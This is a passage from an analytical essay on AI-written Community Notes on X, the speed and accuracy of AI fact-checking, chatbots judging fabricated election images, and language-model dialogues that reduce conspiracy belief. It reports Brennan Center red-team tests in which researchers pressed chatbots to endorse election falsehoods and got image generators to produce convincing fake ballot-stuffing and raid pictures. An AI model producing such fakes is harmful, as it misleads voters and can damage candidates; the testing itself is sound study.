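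The busiest program, Community Writer, comes from X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works under the same rules as outside programs. It first predicts which posts could earn a visible note, so that raters don't spend time on the others. Two versions of Grok each draft up to three notes, and other models reject drafts that resemble recent failures or whose sources don't support them. If its note has not won approval, the program tries again one hour and three hours later. It deletes notes with poor early ratings.

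Raters still catch errors that these filters miss. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found one draft that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 and another that called him a private citizen. Raters voted both down.

Raters also judge whether a post needs correcting at all, and AI programs judge this badly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of seven months of data, found that "note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes. Contributors gave that reason in 50.6 per cent of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent for human ones. For example, one program correctly explained a cartoon character's origin under a post that was only a joke.

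### How AI notes compare with human ones

Li and Bakker's program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes on average. Left-leaning raters found 80 per cent of the AI notes and 68 per cent of the human ones helpful. The figures were 90 and 77 per cent for neutral raters, and 73 and 67 per cent for right-leaning raters. Raters also thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language.

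The preference for AI notes was weaker when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71.0 per cent of these comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8 per cent and the human note higher in 13.2 per cent.

Of the AI notes, 13.1 per cent became visible, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. X's algorithm gives low scores to notes with few ratings, and the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings against 51 for the human notes. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66 per cent of their notes before the AI submitted its own. Among notes written within an hour of each other, 21.6 per cent of the AI notes and 22.8 per cent of the human notes became visible.

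R Street's results look much better for AI. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and 18.0 per cent of them became visible, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. For notes on politics, the rates were 15.8 and 5.7 per cent. But people can write a note on any post, while the AI accounts choose from posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts and found no such lead for AI, so I suspect that much of R Street's gap comes from the choice of posts.

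None of these ratings measures accuracy directly. Contributors can find a mistaken note helpful, or reject a correct one as unnecessary.

AI programs nonetheless now write many of the Community Notes shown on X. The news site Indicator found that they wrote about 18 per cent of visible notes in early January 2026, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent in the first three weeks of May. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which also counts notes that AI drafted and people revised, recorded a peak AI share of 58.8 per cent on 5 May. In June the Community Writer alone wrote 52 per cent of visible notes. About 59 per cent of the posts with a visible note had at least one written by AI.

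If the Community Writer repeatedly misjudges some kind of picture, the same error will affect about half of the corrections on X. X also runs the program, and its own staff evaluated it, though the company publishes the data and the program's code.

### Which part of the delay AI shortens

A note's delay has three parts: the time until a writer finds the post, the time spent drafting, and the time until raters approve the note.

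**Detection.** Miller and colleagues recorded how old posts were when they reached the AI programs in June 2026. X sorts the posts into four feeds according to how many users have questioned them. A post enters the broadest feed after one user questions it, for example by asking Grok whether it is true. The other three feeds require formal requests for a note. Posts reached the broadest feed at a median age of 185 minutes, and a tenth of them arrived within nine minutes. In the other three feeds, the median age ranged from 8.8 to 10.1 hours. X opens the broadest feed only to programs with a good record of approved notes.

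Compared with a person, a program should save the most time on drafting. Lead Stories needed about three hours to check the Epstein picture. In X's 18-minute best case, finding the post and writing the note together took less than four minutes, if the company's two published times describe the same note.

**Rating.** R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours from submission to verdict and human notes took 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Both medians fell during the study, to about five hours by early 2026. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI notes that became visible took longer than the human ones (7.4 hours against 5.9), but AI and human notes written within an hour of each other took about equally long.

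AI therefore speeds up drafting, and it also speeds up detection when a program can use the broadest feed. By June 2026 the Community Writer had submitted the first surviving note on 60 per cent of the posts where someone else also wrote one. The previous winter, people had usually been faster than Li and Bakker's program.

The table below uses the formula for reposts prevented to estimate how much this helps. It assumes ten minutes for drafting, six hours for rating, a note that prevents 49 per cent of later reposts, and the same curve of reposts over time as before.

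| How the program finds the post | Age of post when found | Note appears after | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest feed, fastest tenth | 9 minutes | 6.3 hours | 22% |
| Broadest feed, median | 3.1 hours | 9.3 hours | 17% |
| Second-broadest feed, median | 8.8 hours | 15 hours | About 10% |
| Narrowest feed, median | 10.1 hours | 16.2 hours | About 10% |

A note from the broadest feed prevents about 17 per cent of reposts, compared with about 10 per cent for the typical 2025 note, which took 15 hours to arrive. Notes from the narrower feeds arrive no sooner than the typical note. Only about a quarter of the Community Writer's visible notes came through the broadest feed, so most of its notes probably gained less than the second row suggests.

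These figures are rough because adding medians does not give the median of the total, and because the ages cover every post in a feed, while popular posts may move through the system faster. If a note prevents 62 per cent of later reposts instead of 49, all the percentages rise by about a quarter.

While rating takes six hours, even a program that found and checked every fake instantly could prevent only about 22 per cent of reposts. Beyond that, getting more ratings sooner would help most. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of notes awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to appear. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes stuck for lack of ratings and projected that about 6,200 would succeed if people rated them. That projection is probably too optimistic, because notes with few ratings are often on posts that few people saw. *Needs More Ratings*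 (2026) proposes changing the rule X uses to select notes so that good ones are more likely to appear.

The number of notes has grown more than their speed. X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it allowed AI note writers. If the extra notes are on similarly popular posts, adding notes has prevented more reposts than showing each one sooner.

### Asking a chatbot directly

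Many users ask a chatbot for a fact check instead of waiting for a note. According to Indicator, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 in which users tagged Grok to fact-check another post, and reported the figure in a working paper. When other wordings and requests to the chatbot Perplexity are included, the total was almost 1.4 million, or 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two chatbots on X.

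Grok may be replacing some Community Notes. In another working paper, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to predict how the notes programme would have developed without it. Over the next three months, there were fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than predicted. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also found fewer notes, but do not attribute the drop to Grok.

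The switch matters because a note appears under the post for everyone, while a chatbot's answer mainly helps the person who asked and those who read the replies. But X now uses questions to Grok to put posts in the broadest feed, so a user who asks "is this true?" can also help start a note.

Chatbots seem fairly reliable on well-known election falsehoods. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested six of them between February and August 2026. Researchers wrote questions based on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, then pressed the chatbots to endorse claims about rigged machines or voting by non-citizens. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six refused every time. They did make smaller mistakes. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker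 could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

These falsehoods have circulated for years, and officials, courts and journalists have published plenty of evidence against them, but no such record exists for a fake photograph posted ten minutes ago.

### Fabricated images

The Brennan Center's researchers also asked AI tools to make fake election material. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and one of a raid on a voter registration drive. The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made.

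A new California law has not yet solved this problem. Since 2 August 2026, it has required large AI companies to mark the images their tools make and to offer the public a free way to detect them. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots were not looking for those marks. Journalists examined thirteen companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, and Compliance Week reported that several platforms still had no detection tool.

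The fakes are also getting easier to make. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the spring tests on six image generators in October and found that the only company to improve was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had put a visible logo on its picture of the blue-haired "voter" in California, but it no longer put one on its pictures.

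AI models can sometimes spot fakes well. Gemini found Google's invisible watermark in that same picture, and the study of AI-made portraits described earlier found that the best models are now better at this than people in their twenties. But a watermark check fails when the image comes from another company's tool or has lost its watermark, and a portrait is a simpler test than a crowded scene with a political caption.

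On Community Notes, the advantage of Li and Bakker's program over human writers was largest on text-only posts, smaller on posts with images, and smallest on posts with video. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The researchers think this is because the program could not run a reverse image search or check for SynthID, and they suggest adding both.

R Street is more favourable, suggesting that AI has a natural advantage in finding manipulated media. AI programs marked 39.4 per cent of the posts they wrote about as containing such media, compared with 13.3 per cent for human writers. However, these figures show only how often the programs applied that label, not how often they were right. Users may also ask for notes on suspicious pictures more often than on other posts.

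A cheapfake is easier for these programs to check because there is an original to find. The Community Writer takes screenshots of a post's pictures and of the sources its draft cites. If the draft says that someone has reused old footage, the source must show exactly the same footage, or the program drops the note. For a wholly fabricated scene, which has no original, a program can look for a watermark, for visual errors or, as PolitiFact and Lead Stories do, for news reports of the event.

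Checking for news reports takes time to become useful. Ten minutes after a real arrest of a candidate, there may be no more coverage than there would be of a fake one. After three hours, the absence of any news report is strong evidence that a photograph of a famous politician in handcuffs is fake. An AI program that relies on missing reports will therefore be least reliable in the first minutes, when a correct verdict would prevent the most reposts. A surviving watermark or a statement from the candidate's office would settle the question sooner.

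### What a fast wrong verdict costs

In October 2025 the television channel MSNBC posted a clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI program with the username Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. Raters never approved the draft, but contributors could see it, and someone took a screenshot. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that he later deleted, and other users accused MSNBC of manipulation. The program eventually posted a correction to its note.

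In this case the rating system worked as intended, but the error still spread because people treated a draft as final. This kind of error is also more damaging to politics because it casts doubt on genuine footage, as the false fact checks of the Green Deal video did. A politician who wants to deny a real scandal could cite a chatbot's mistaken answer.

AI judges may lean towards calling true claims false. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assesses news reporting, found that its AI judge agreed only moderately with expert fact-checkers and was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. A fact-checker rechecked more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and experts had accepted. In 60 per cent of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous, but the other 40 per cent were apparently the judge's errors.

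X could shorten the delay by showing AI notes without waiting for raters. On the assumptions in the table, a note based on the broadest feed would then appear after 3.3 hours and prevent about 30 per cent of reposts instead of 17. But in R Street's data, raters rejected about one AI note for every eight they approved, and most notes never got a verdict. X would be showing all of these too. Many of the rejected notes were accurate but unnecessary. Showing those does less harm than a false accusation, though readers could learn to ignore notes.

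Withdrawing a mistaken note would repair only part of the damage. If X attached a wrong note to a genuine video as soon as it was posted and removed the note six hours later, about 55 per cent of the video's reposts would already have happened. People who had seen the note would learn of the mistake only if they came across the withdrawal separately.

A workable compromise would be to publish notes quickly only when the evidence is hard to misread, such as a watermark or an exact match with older footage, and to wait for raters on everything else. A note based on a watermark should mention only that AI was used, and leave whether the event happened to a later verdict.

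### AI dialogue while events unfold

A chatbot can answer a person's particular reasons for believing something, rather than only give a verdict. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works in the days after a shocking event, when little is known. One experiment took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

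The 472 participants in the Trump experiment and the 1,042 in the Kirk experiment were Americans who suspected a conspiracy. They described their theory in their own words and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue against it. Others read a list of the known facts, and a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

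Compared with the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It outperformed the list of facts by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The effect did not clearly differ between Republicans and Democrats. Average conspiracy belief on the study's measures was around 65, so the effect was modest, and most people who suspected a plot probably still did.

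The model relied less on evidence after the attempt on Trump's life, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, than it did in conversations about old conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds, and referred them to reliable sources. After Kirk's murder, when more was known, it argued much as it did about the old theories.

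The benefit showed some sign of lasting. Two months later, police charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. People who had debated the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment had weaker results. The conversations did not change beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though they lowered belief in conspiracies generally by 3.3 points, a barely significant result.

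These results apply only indirectly to fabricated pictures. Participants discussed explanations of real events, and nobody asked the model whether a photograph was genuine. If someone's belief had been based mainly on a fake photograph of a second gunman, the model would have had to judge the image, which most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests did badly. A chatbot that mistakenly called the photograph authentic could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken.

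The cautious style of argument might still transfer. A chatbot that can't tell whether an arrest photograph is real can explain that no court, police force or newsroom has confirmed the arrest, and suggest waiting. That advice is sound whether the picture is fake or genuine, so it avoids the worst harm of a fast, wrong verdict. But it may leave the viewer undecided after the picture has already affected their opinion of the candidate.

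Reaching people would be harder on a social network than in a study. Costello and colleagues recruited believers and had them hold a conversation of several turns, but a social network user who is sure the arrest happened has little reason to tag Grok under a picture of it. The experiments also measured belief in conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether a conversation would restore a politician's reputation, which fact checks of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes failed to do.
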